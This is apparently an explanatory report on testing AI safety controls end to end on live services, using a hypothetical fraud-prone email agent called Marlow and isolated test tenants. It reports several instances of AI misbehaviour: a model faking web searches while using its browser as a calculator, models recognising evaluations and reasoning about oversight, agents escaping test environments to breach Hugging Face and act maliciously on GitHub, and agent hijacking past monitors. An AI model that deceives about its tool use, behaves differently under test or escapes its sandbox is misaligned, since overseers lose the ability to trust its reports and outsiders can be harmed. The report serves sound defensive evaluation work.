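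The way an evaluator groups requests also affects the chance of reaching a wrong server. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, 200 separate conversations have about an 80% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, but 200 messages in one conversation have only a 0.8% chance if follow-ups always stay on the same server.

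The choice of route can affect the results even more. Misrouting reached 16% on Anthropic's own interface, but it peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A tester using only Vertex AI would almost certainly have concluded that nothing was wrong.

### Configuration faults in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent has several controls against biological misuse. The model is trained to refuse, a two-stage monitor scans user messages, tool calls and the final output, and OpenAI can ban accounts. The first stage of the monitor is the biology classifier described above. The second determines whether the content is dangerous, and it caught about 84% of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set of examples. The percentages for both stages measure how well each classifies the text it receives, so they don't account for text that never reaches the monitor because the product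 is misconfigured.

The AI Security Institute found mistakes of roughly that kind when it tested the product end to end. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), malicious content could enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed this by changing the configuration, and it describes the end-to-end testing as especially beneficial. Between May and August 2025, the Institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product changes, and others to changes in enforcement or further classifier training. The Institute's own *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that it had in-depth access but leaves the findings to the developers, so OpenAI has given the only public account of these faults.

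The Institute used prototypes and model variants without some of the usual guardrails, rather than testing the production request path. It could also read the monitor's reasoning, and it had OpenAI switch off account bans. These conditions helped it find more faults in less time, but its results can't show how often an ordinary customer would have found them. Towards the end, developing an attack that worked broadly required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before succeeding. That seems plausible, but this testing couldn't confirm it because the bans were switched off.

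OpenAI tested its enforcement separately by sending two days of red-teamers' traffic through its automated and human review. Staff banned the accounts of everyone who had been active. This shows that the process could end in a ban, but it is weaker evidence of how the process would handle a real attacker, because OpenAI doesn't report how long each ban took or whether the reviewers knew whose accounts they were.

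The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested OpenAI's agent after its release. It found two software flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker because the product's other protections blocked their use. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded in about half of its attempts. A team that examined each flaw separately might have concluded that neither was a threat. OpenAI fixed both within one business day.

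### Simulating a deployment

A developer can't send tests through the production path of a model it hasn't released. OpenAI researchers have tried to get close. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that starts from real conversations with an earlier model:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent traffic, together with everything that came before them in the conversation, and remove identifying details.
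2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading procedure to the new model's real conversations and compare.

The forecast for behaviour c, written r_c(X → Y), is the rate at which new model X shows the behaviour in conversations taken from older model Y. It is meant to predict r_c(X), the rate once X is in use.

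The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

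The forecasts were good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 comparable cases, the frequency of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, while OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got it right in 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better on average. The researchers had revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

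The biggest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own production conversations. The model and the type of conversation were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come mainly from the environment in which the model ran. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. If the simulated environment had matched production perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline, the software that generates the replies, and the one in production. They have since addressed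 this.

This result strongly supports testing on the real path. The researchers had the model itself, real conversations and inside knowledge of the production system, but an engineering difference still made one estimate wrong by a factor of 21. An outside evaluator who builds a copy of Marlow would have less to work with. The copy would still be useful, since most of the researchers' forecasts were closer, generally within a factor of two to five. But the evaluator can't tell which estimates are far off without measurements from production.

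The study also compared how easily a model could recognise different kinds of test. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. They also measured how often the model that produced the transcripts had reasoned about oversight.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as an evaluation | Contained metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.12% |
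| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Traditional evaluations | 98.9–100% | 0.84–76% |

The 5.38% are false alarms, largely from users who were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The detector seems to have relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions. Sending a test through the production request path would not remove these features. If an evaluator sends Marlow an exam question from an ordinary account, the question arrives by the same route as ordinary requests but still differs from them in content.

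Tools made the simulation harder. A model that edits files or sends network requests needs responses to those actions, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the researchers wanted to forecast. They therefore had a second model invent the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model then had to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no extra help. When the simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

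Outside evaluators usually have no production conversations to start from. The researchers repeated the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent OpenAI data. That is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, at least for OpenAI's models in ordinary chat.

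A simulated deployment is realistic, but it measures only what the model writes. It doesn't test live controls, such as whether Marlow's permission check would stop forty emails or whether anyone would suspend the account. It also doesn't give a miss rate, which would require the number of people who asked for harmful help. GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 replies, exactly as forecast, but most of those 100,000 replies were to harmless messages. And a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

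### Other ways to exercise a live service

The procedure at the start of this section uses scheduled synthetic requests, which the evaluator writes. Operators have other options, and each covers a different part of the request path.

| Variant | What it exercises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled synthetic requests | Every component, from the public entry point to human review | Attacks that the evaluator hasn't thought of |
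| Copied traffic | How a second classifier or model handles real requests | Login, real actions and the effect of a block |
| Replay of a recorded incident | Whether monitoring raises an alert, and how soon | How the attacker would react to an intervention |
| Test items in a live review stream | Reviewers' decisions under their normal workload | Everything that happens before an item reaches them |

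With copied traffic, Marlow sends each customer's request to the live system and a duplicate to a second system, whose output nobody receives. The requests are real, but nobody has labelled them, so the operator can see where two classifiers disagree without knowing which one is right. The second system must also not send emails, or suppliers would receive each one twice.

A replay uses an incident whose outcome is already known. Business Today reports that OpenAI ran the recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in through its expanded monitoring. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original incident. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it expanded the monitoring, and a new attack may look different. The replay also can't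 show how quickly staff would have acted. A real incident in September 2026 gives better evidence of response time. A model in training reached the live internet, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

Inserted test items measure how well the people at the end of the path perform. Airport security calls this method threat image projection: software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that the weapon was not real. Marlow's operator could do the same by placing ten invented fraud cases among the week's 500 alerts. If the reviewers dismiss three, they have missed 30%. This tests the reviewers when they are as busy and tired as usual, which a training exercise can't reproduce. But because the invented cases go straight into the queue,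 the result doesn't show whether Marlow would have raised those alerts. The proportion of invented cases also matters, because reviewers who meet an obvious fraud every few minutes may stay more alert than those who see one a month.

### Cost, repeatability and harm

A fair objection to live testing is that it uses many accounts and a lot of reviewer time. With Marlow's limit of five alerts and its 92% alert rate, each account lasts for about 5.4 fraudulent requests. A test of 200 requests needs about 37 accounts and produces about 184 alerts, which would take a reviewer about 15 hours at five minutes each.

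A less demanding arrangement is to run the full test every few months and a small one every day. The daily test might be ten requests that working controls almost always stop, so even one miss is a reason to investigate. If a classifier is missing from a whole route, a daily test on that route should reveal the problem almost at once. Rare faults take longer to find because the test requests may not reach them. When only 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, ten requests a day have about an 8% chance of reaching it on any given day, and about a 91% chance over 30 days.

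Live results are also hard to repeat because the service keeps changing. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one release than between models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The variation is useful information for someone who wants to know what customers are getting. But results from Marlow's live path need to be reported with their date, and explaining a change still requires a laboratory test.

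The most serious objection is that live tests can hurt people. In one of its cybersecurity evaluations, the AI Security Institute gave agents internet access and disabled the developers' classifiers. Agents then carried out malicious activity on the code-sharing platform GitHub, and the Institute had to work with GitHub to remove what an agent had left behind. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* describes tests overseen by the company Irregular Security in which models broke into outside websites and systems. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, says this happened because staff had not set up the isolation as intended, but he has disclosed few technical details.

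The Institute's evaluation took place with safety controls deliberately removed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. A production-path test is safer in this respect because it keeps the ordinary controls on. Testing only in a sealed laboratory also has a drawback, since the best way to test some models' hacking abilities may be to give them controlled access to realistic online environments, as Lahav and the AI Security Institute both argue.

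Still, an evaluator measuring a miss rate expects some harmful requests to succeed, about 16 of 200 in Marlow's case. As a backup to using the evaluator's own mailboxes as recipients, the operator can set the mail server to deliver the test tenant's messages only to those mailboxes. If both precautions fail, real suppliers will receive a request for their passwords.

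## How an isolated test tenant works

The mail server can divert the evaluator's messages only if something distinguishes them from customers' messages, and other parts of Marlow need the same distinction. If the evaluator used an ordinary account with no test marker, billing would invoice the fraudulent requests, and Marlow's usage statistics would show a jump in fraud. The test requests would also distort the input classifier's training data if engineers retrained it on confirmed fraud. If Marlow caught 920 of 1,000 fraudulent requests from customers in a month and 184 of the evaluator's 200, one in six confirmed examples would come from the evaluator. The retrained classifier would probably do better on the next test than on new kinds of fraud.

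A separate copy of the service, known as a staging environment, keeps tests away from customers but may not continue to match the live service. Banda (2022), in *Moving e2e testing into production with multi-tenancy for increased speed and reliability*, reports that the staging environment at DoorDash, a food delivery company, had little monitoring because no customers depended on it. Developers installed unstable versions there, many teams began to ignore it, and it ended up without some critical functions. Such a copy might contain an old version of a safety control or lack the control entirely.

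CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source infrastructure software, describes three levels of isolation. Each test can have its own machines and databases, have its own queues on shared machines, or share everything and rely on a label attached to each request. Labelled requests suit tests of safety controls best because they run through the same components as customers' requests.

Uber, the ride-hailing company, has described a design of this kind in several publications since 2019. It is mainly for testing new code before release. A developer starts the new version of one service in a sandbox, a temporary isolated area. Test requests go to that version but otherwise use production services. The mechanisms that keep Uber's tests away from its customers are useful to an evaluator of safety controls, but the redirection to a new version is not, because the evaluator wants to test what customers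 have.

*Shifting E2E Testing Left at Uber* (Uber, 2024) reports several thousand tests covering more than 1,000 services, and a 71% fall in incidents per 1,000 code changes in 2023, though other changes that year may have contributed to the fall. Liu and Tsui's slides from a 2024 talk, *Testing @ Uber*, list moving away from testing directly against production among the company's next steps.

### Accounts and credentials

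Most of Uber's interfaces act on one account at a time, so a request from a test account normally changes only that account's data. *Simplifying Developer Testing Through SLATE* (Srivastava, Srivastava and Rathi, 2022) explains that trips and orders created by a test rider also count as test data. A few functions, such as matching riders with drivers, connect accounts and need extra protection. Otherwise, a real driver might go to collect a passenger who doesn't exist.

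Marlow's test tenant could be a fictional joinery firm with several employees, each with an ordinary login. If an employee changes a setting or deletes a file, it affects only the firm, but an email reaches people outside the tenant.

The service then has to recognise the tenant without help from the person using it. At Uber, a gateway at the public edge looks up the user's account. If a developer has linked that account to a test environment, the gateway attaches the label, so a tester can use the normal phone app. DoorDash instead put a setting in its app that adds a test header to each request. Servers at the edge remove the header from any request that comes from outside the company's private network, so outsiders can't use it.

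DoorDash's arrangement is secure, but an evaluator of Marlow needs to connect over the public internet, as customers do. Identifying test traffic by looking up the account works from anywhere and makes forgery harder. A fraudster who could attach a test marker might use Marlow for free, and might even divert reports of the fraud to an unmonitored address. OpenTelemetry's *Baggage*, part of the documentation for a widely used set of tracing tools, warns that data carried with a request has no built-in integrity check. The CNCF suggests signed tokens. Marlow's gateway should also delete any marker that arrives from outside and set its own from the account record.

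Uber also gives its sandboxes identities that other services can verify cryptographically, and excludes them from leader election, the procedure that selects one of several copies of a service to coordinate their work. Otherwise, if Marlow's engineers tried out next month's account-enforcement program in a sandbox, that copy could become the leader and start suspending customers with untested code.

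### Carrying the marker from service to service

One request to Marlow triggers many internal requests, and each of them needs the marker. Uber's marker is a short string, such as "product-foo/testing/TID1234". Ordinary requests also have a marker, with "production" in place of "testing".

The label travels as baggage, the term for named values carried in a request's headers. Software libraries automatically copy baggage into each further call, so engineers don't have to add it by hand in every service. Because the copying is automatic, baggage may also reach outside companies' interfaces, as OpenTelemetry warns. If Marlow's model ran on another company's servers, the label could go there with the prompt, so the last component inside Marlow should remove the label first.

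Queues need more care because a request's headers are gone by the time its messages are collected. After Marlow approves the forty emails, they wait in a queue until a separate program collects them, and by then the original request has finished. Uber modified its message-queue software to label every message with the tenant of the request that produced it. Production programs receive both test and ordinary messages, while a sandbox receives only messages with its own label. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the label can still be lost when a later event starts a new request, unless developers have stored the label with the event.

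Some jobs don't start with a request. For example, Marlow might run a scheduled summary of each account's activity at midnight. For such jobs, CNCF suggests putting the tenant's identity in the stored data, where the program can find it.

Liu and Tsui advise developers to plan for dropped markers, since even a reliable system will lose a few. If each of eight components independently drops the marker once in 1,000 requests, one or two of the evaluator's 200 requests will lose it along the way. Marlow's mail server should therefore check the sending account as well as the marker.

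### Storage, logs and alerts

For data that involves more than one account, Uber's services typically separate test data in one of two ways. Some keep it in a logically separate datastore. Others put it in the production database with an extra column for the tenant, and include the tenant in every search over a range of records. Gud (2019), in *Multi-Tenancy in a Microservice Architecture*, considers separate storage better for isolation but thinks the column may be less work to operate. If a search of a shared database omits the tenant, a fictional supplier could appear in a real office's address book.

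DoorDash uses both. Its test tenant has a separate database, and a column within it separates one group of tests from another. Production requires a unique phone number for every user, but the test database allows users without one, which makes test users easier to create. This does little harm when testing a food order. In Marlow it would defeat any control that limits how many accounts one phone number can open, so Marlow's test storage should keep all the rules of the real database.

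Uber labels logs and metrics with the tenant so that people can filter out tests. In Marlow, the service must still log test requests, and the filter must apply only when someone compiles usage statistics. Account-level enforcement reads flags from the same log, so it would never count a fifth alert if the log omitted test requests.

Uber's alerting system doesn't page anyone when test traffic fails, so engineers aren't woken at night by a deliberate error. Marlow can do the same with alerts about breakdowns, but not with alerts about suspected fraud. If both kinds go through one system that ignores test traffic, Marlow's reviewers will never receive a test case.

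### Sinks for outward effects

A sink is a component that receives outgoing actions, such as emails or payments, and stops them from reaching anyone outside the test. Gud suggests that a payment service could replace its bank connection with a stand-in for test traffic, or use the bank's own test connection if one exists.

Marlow should divert the fake notices only at the final delivery step, so that the test still covers the permission check, the queue and the mail server's limits. The sink should return the receipts and errors that the real destination would, because a missing receipt could change what Marlow does next.

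A second barrier is to restrict who can interact with the tenant. At DoorDash, test customers can't order from real restaurants and real couriers don't receive test orders. The address book at Marlow's joinery firm could likewise contain only suppliers the evaluator invented.

### Who may read the marker

Storage may read the marker to put data in the right place, and billing may read it to leave tests off the invoices. Usage reporting may read it too. The marker must be hidden from every component that makes safety decisions, including the model, so it must not appear in the model's context. A classifier doesn't need the marker, and any change the marker caused in its behavior would be a measurement error.

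Uber's design follows this rule only in part. Srivastava and colleagues say that services treat test and production requests alike and contain no logic for routing tests. But every service can read the label, and Gud gives the example of a phone verification service that could skip its check for test users. Skipping the check is reasonable for testing whether rides work, but if the check is there to keep out fraudsters, skipping it creates a special evaluation mode.

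Automatic copying makes such shortcuts easy, so Marlow's engineers need to block access rather than rely on everyone to remember the rule. They can place a small program in front of each safety control to remove the marker and store it under the request's number. After the control decides, the program puts the marker back. An automated check can also reject any new code in a safety control that refers to the marker.

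The rule has to cover anything that reveals the marker. A classifier could identify the test just as easily from a list of test account numbers or an email domain that only evaluators use. The model might also receive the tenant's label through a tool. If Marlow looks up a supplier and returns the whole database row, the tenant column enters the model's context along with the supplier's address.

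The table shows how Marlow handles one test request. An employee of the joinery firm asks Marlow to send the fake bank notice to forty suppliers.

| Component | May it read the marker? | What it does with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Public entry point | No | Applies the ordinary rate limit and deletes any marker sent from outside |
| Login | No, but it adds the marker after accepting the user | Checks the password and permissions as for any customer |
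| Input classifier | No | Judges the text of the prompt |
| Model | No | Refuses, or proposes forty emails |
| File and address storage | Yes | Returns the joinery firm's data without the tenant column |
| Tool-permission check | No | Decides whether this user may send the emails |
| Email queue | Yes | Stores the marker with each message |
| Mail server, sending limits | No | Rejects messages that break the ordinary limits |
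| Mail server, final delivery | Yes | Delivers only to the evaluator's mailboxes |
| Output classifier | No | Judges Marlow's closing message |
| Account-level enforcement | No | Counts alerts and suspends the account at the fifth |
| Human review | No | Shows the reviewer the same information as for a customer |
| Billing | Yes | Leaves the request off the invoice |
| Usage statistics and training data | Yes | Exclude the request |

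The mail server appears twice because it contains both a safety control and a sink. Its engineers have to separate the two so that only the final delivery step can read the marker. Billing may need the same split. If Marlow checks new customers' payment cards to deter fraud, that check has to run as usual, and only the later invoicing step may treat the test differently.

Because reviewers can't see the marker, a real customer's case may wait behind an invented one. Marlow's operator can limit the delay by sending fewer tests or hiring more reviewers.

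### Meta's simulated users

Uber and DoorDash mostly test whether a product works, but Meta has also used isolated accounts to test whether people can misuse one. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes WW, a simulation in which bots operate test accounts on Facebook's real infrastructure. To study scams, one bot learns by trial and error to find suitable victims, while other bots follow fixed rules to behave like likely targets. The researchers can change what the bots can see or do and measure whether scamming becomes harder.

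The platform's own privacy rules keep the bots away from real users, and a software layer between the bots and the platform limits their actions. Messages between bots still pass through the production back-end code. *A Facebook-scale simulator to detect harmful behaviors* (Facebook, 2020) gives the example of bots that try to buy guns or drugs, so that researchers can see whether they get past the safeguards. The project was still at a research stage at the time.

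Ahlgren and colleagues accept that the platform needs a limited ability to identify bots, to keep them out of its metrics. This matches the permitted uses of the marker in Marlow. But the bots called Facebook's internal software directly, instead of sending web requests or using the app as users do. A simulated scammer could therefore reveal weaknesses in how the platform protects potential victims, but not in controls at the public entry point.

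Meta later built larger populations of test users. *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 82,177 accounts, whose simulated owners post and exchange messages every day. These accounts use the same back-end systems and interfaces as real ones. Over 21,000 employees had each taken over an account to try out features by hand.

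In automated tests of five Meta apps, accounts with a simulated history revealed on average 115% more faults than empty ones. The faults were ordinary software errors, so the figure doesn't measure how many more safety control failures an evaluator would find. But it suggests that testing with a newly created joinery firm and an empty mailbox would leave much of Marlow's code unused.

Repeated testing can also make an account less useful. After enough tests, an account at Meta might have no unread notifications left to open, so Alshahwan and colleagues limit how often automated tests can use each account and then retire it. Marlow's evaluator would have to replace accounts anyway, because working controls will suspend them.

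### When the effect is part of the control

A sink for emails doesn't interfere with a test of the fraud controls, because those controls have already run by the time an email leaves. But if Marlow's tenant intercepted a suspension, the account would stay open, and the test would show only that Marlow had decided to suspend it.

The simplest solution is to let the suspension happen. It affects only an invented firm, and the evaluator can confirm the suspension by trying to log in. If Marlow also blocks the payment card or network address behind a suspended account, the evaluator needs cards and addresses that no real customer uses.

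Exemptions for test accounts can grow, as they did at Facebook. Cheever (2007), in *Test Accounts for App Developers*, announced that staff would not disable developers' test accounts for being fake, which they can't avoid, but might disable them for any other violation. Facebook's *Test Users*, updated in April 2026, also exempts test users from spam detection. Singh, a Facebook engineer, had explained that these accounts don't need monitoring because they can't interact with real users. That reasoning holds for a developer checking a login button, but not for someone testing the spam detection, because the accounts are exempt from it.

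Reports to the authorities are harder to test, because the police should not receive a report of an invented crime. Yet the decision to report can be the most important part of the control. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described such a decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge. After staff reviewed the case, OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. O'Leary says the company would refer the same account today under its revised criteria.

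A test of this control has to include the reviewer's decision, so the sink belongs after that decision. Marlow would prepare the report exactly as it would for a customer. Only the program that transmits the report would read the marker, and it would send the report to a test address that returns an ordinary-looking receipt.

Some authorities provide a separate address for test reports. In the United States, online services report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). ROOST's *NCMEC CyberTipline* explains how Coop, an open-source tool for content moderators, connects to NCMEC. NCMEC has a test address that discards reports and issues separate credentials for testing. Coop labels test reports in its own database and shows them only to the reviewer who submitted them.

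However, Coop sets the address for the whole server, so one server can't send a test tenant's reports to the test address and customers' reports to the real one. The default is the test address, which protects NCMEC from accidental reports during development. But if someone forgot to change the setting on a live server, real reports could go to an address that discards them. After a real report, Coop can also tell the platform to preserve the user's data as evidence, but it skips this step for test reports, so a test doesn't cover it.

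A sink can't show that a real report would reach the authority. If the authority agrees, the operator can check this separately by sending a harmless message over the live connection. The operator could instead arrange to send the authority complete test reports, clearly labelled as tests. This covers more of the process, but it takes up investigators' time, and a lost label could lead them to investigate a crime that never happened. For routine tests, a sink and a separate connection check are better.

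### What a correctly built tenant guarantees

Each guarantee in the table depends on one mechanism. The operator can use a second account of its own, which Marlow treats as an ordinary customer's, to check that mechanism without sending harmful requests.

| Guarantee | Mechanism | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts and customers can't read each other's stored data | Separate storage, or a tenant filter on every query | Put a unique phrase in each account and search for it from the other |
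| Test emails and payments don't leave through the channels that have sinks | Sinks that check both the marker and the account | Send a harmless email to an outside mailbox the evaluator owns and confirm that it doesn't arrive |
| Suspending a test account doesn't suspend a customer | Enforcement that acts on one account, with cards and addresses no customer shares | Have a test account suspended and confirm that the second account still works |
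| Tests stay out of invoices, usage statistics and training data | Filters that read the marker | Send exactly 500 harmless test requests and confirm that the customer totals don't include them |
| Customers can't pass their requests off as tests | A gateway that deletes incoming markers and sets its own | Send a forged marker from the second account and confirm that Marlow bills the request |
| Safety controls don't receive the marker | A program that removes it before each control | Put a unique value in the marker and search for it in everything each control and the model received |

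The check on the safety controls needs the most care. Marlow's engineers should search the model's complete context, including the system prompt, the files it opened and the results of its tools, because any of these could contain the marker. If they find no marker, they can rule out an explicit label, but other clues could still reveal the test.

Marlow's engineers should repeat these checks after every change to the service. If a new queue dropped the marker, the evaluator's requests would start to enter the training data, but the fraud results would stay the same. The check with 500 harmless requests would reveal the fault before the next retraining.

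## What tenant isolation does not guarantee

Marlow, the joinery firm, could pass all of these checks, and the evaluator could still get a misleading result or cause harm. Marlow's files are separate from customers' files, but its requests run on the same processors, its alerts go to the same reviewers, and its agent can reach the same internet. The test can therefore affect the service customers get, and their traffic can affect its results. Marlow's account may also differ from those fraudsters use, and its actions may affect outsiders through a channel that has no sink.

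### Customers' traffic changes the test

Suppose Marlow rents its model from another company, which limits how many requests Marlow can send per minute. At the end of the month, when offices send their invoices, customers use up the limit and Marlow passes the overflow to a smaller backup model. Some of the evaluator's 200 requests go there too, because the evaluator's tenant shares the limit with the customers' tenants. If Marlow returns errors instead, an evaluator who counts them as blocked requests will wrongly conclude that Marlow is safer when it is overloaded.

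The test is still realistic because a fraudster would meet the same conditions, but the evaluator needs to record that the result applies to a busy hour at the end of the month.

Less visibly, one account's prompts can speed up replies to another account if the two share a prompt cache. When a language model reads a prompt, it calculates intermediate results for each piece of text. A cache stores these for a while so that the model can reuse them for another prompt with the same opening and start replying sooner. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested which accounts share a cache. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another and timed the start of the reply. They compared 250 such timings with 250 for prompts that nobody had sent before. If replies to the matching prompts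 were reliably faster, the two accounts shared a cache.

In September and October 2024, the researchers found caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of these shared a cache among all customers. At least 5 providers made changes after the researchers warned them. The chat models they tested from Anthropic and OpenAI shared a cache only within one customer's organisation, as the companies' documentation stated.

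A cache shared among all customers can leak a little information from one tenant to another. Someone with a copy of the evaluator's test set could send the opening of one request and infer from a fast reply that the evaluator had probably used it recently. Gu and colleagues found no practical way to recover prompts they didn't already know. Giving each tenant its own cache prevents this leak, but a new tenant's cache starts empty.

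Speed matters for safety when a control has a time limit. Marlow's input classifier is late for 10% of requests on Monday mornings, which raises its effective miss rate from 20% to 28%. Suppose the classifier is a language model with a cache for each tenant. If the evaluator puts the same long supplier list at the start of every request, the classifier can reuse earlier work, so it might always answer in time and miss only 20%. If the evaluator spreads the requests over new accounts with empty caches, the classifier might be late for 15% of them and miss 32%. To get close to 28%, the evaluator has to vary the opening text about as much as customers do.

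Customers' traffic can also change the wording of an answer. Servers process several requests together, and the size of this batch depends on how busy the service is. Batch size can affect the order in which a processor adds long lists of numbers. Because the processor rounds as it goes, the order affects the total. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the processor adds the fours one at a time, but to 1,010 if it adds them to each other first. When two possible next words have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

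Language model services answer the same prompt inconsistently mainly because load and batch size vary, according to researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, quoted in Willison (2025). The inconsistency remains even when engineers turn off random word choice. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, but all 1,000 matched once the researchers used calculations that don't depend on batch size. Morph, which sells a code-editing service, estimates that these calculations need about 34% more computing, so many operators may decide against them.

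There is no obvious reason for this variation to favour test requests, so it should mostly add scatter to the miss rate. It can mislead an evaluator who compares single answers, though. Suppose Marlow refuses a borderline request 70% of the time, whoever sends it. If the evaluator sends it once from the test tenant and once from an ordinary account, the outcomes will differ with probability

$$2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$$

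even though Marlow treats both accounts alike. The remedy is to send each request many times. Switching on the batch-independent calculations for the test tenant alone would make the answers more consistent, but it would also create a special evaluation mode.

### The test changes the service for customers

The test marker can't keep the evaluator's requests out of the safety controls' own workload and records, because those controls must not receive it.

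Suppose customers send Marlow 250,000 requests a week, and 500 of these raise alerts, a rate of 0.20%. One week the evaluator adds 200 fraudulent requests, of which 184 raise alerts. The rate becomes

$$\frac{500 + 184}{250{,}000 + 200} \approx 0.27\%$$

The evaluator has increased the traffic by less than 0.1% but the number of alerts by 37%, because every test request is fraudulent and very few customer requests are.

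This can weaken Marlow if its controls adjust to the alert rate. Suppose the reviewers can handle 500 alerts a week, so every Sunday a program resets the input classifier's threshold to the level at which the past week's traffic would have produced exactly 500. After the test, the program raises the threshold to remove 184 alerts. The following week, without a test, customers' requests produce only about 366 alerts if the test requests scored much like the others. If the test requests were blatant and scored higher than everything else, the program would have removed only customers' alerts, leaving 316. Some of the missing alerts would have been false alarms, but Marlow would also let through fraud that it would have stopped a week earlier.

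The Sunday program doesn't rule on individual requests, so it can avoid this by reading the marker and ignoring the tests. The threshold then ends up where it would have been without them. This doesn't work for a control that adjusts during the test, such as one that raises the threshold whenever more than 100 alerts are waiting, because it would have to identify the test requests to ignore their alerts. The evaluator can instead send fewer requests at a time. Limiting test alerts to 5% of the usual weekly number would allow 25 alerts, or about 27 requests, a week, and the full test of 200 requests would take more than seven weeks.

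Test accounts can also distort how Marlow assesses real customers. Suppose the evaluator sets up all 37 accounts as joinery firms, and Marlow suspends every one. Marlow also has 60 genuine joinery customers with clean records. If it estimates the risk of a new account from the suspension rate in its trade, it will get 38% for joiners and may start blocking honest firms' emails. The operator should exclude test accounts from these rates, and the evaluator should spread the accounts over many trades in case the exclusion fails.

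Some of the contamination affects the next test. Suppose Marlow adds the text of every confirmed fraud to a blocklist that stops identical messages. After one test, 184 of the evaluator's 200 messages are on the list. If each message has an independent 8% chance of getting through each time it is sent, repeating the test without the blocklist should produce about 16 misses. With the blocklist, only the 16 messages missing from it can get through, and on average about one does. The measured miss rate falls from 8% to about 0.6%, although Marlow is no better at stopping new kinds of fraud. The evaluator therefore needs new wording for each test.

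Even the filters that are allowed to read the marker can fail. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its training runs had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and traced the error to several misconfigurations. The company works hard to prevent such training because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. A misconfigured filter could similarly let test data into training. To check for this, the evaluator can give each test email an ordinary-looking invoice number that occurs nowhere else, and Marlow's engineers can search the training data for those numbers.

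### New accounts and old ones

The joinery firm opened its account last week. An account-level control may use an account's age, payments, earlier alerts and normal level of activity, and a new account has almost none of this history.

A short history can make Marlow stricter. If new accounts may send only ten emails a day, the fake bank notice will reach at most ten of the forty suppliers, whatever the classifiers decide. But a short history can also help a fraudster, because Marlow has no normal pattern to compare with the joinery firm's first forty messages. An office that has written to two or three suppliers a day for four years looks suspicious when it suddenly sends forty identical messages. History can also affect the model's answers, as with OpenAI's stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts.

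The evaluator can choose between three kinds of test population, which measure different things.

| Accounts | How Marlow might treat them | Whose success the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh: opened for the test, with no history | Low sending limits and extra checks, but no normal pattern to compare with | A fraudster who signs up in order to commit fraud |
| Aged: several months of ordinary, paid use | Higher limits and fewer checks, but sudden changes stand out | A patient fraudster, or someone who has taken over a customer's account |
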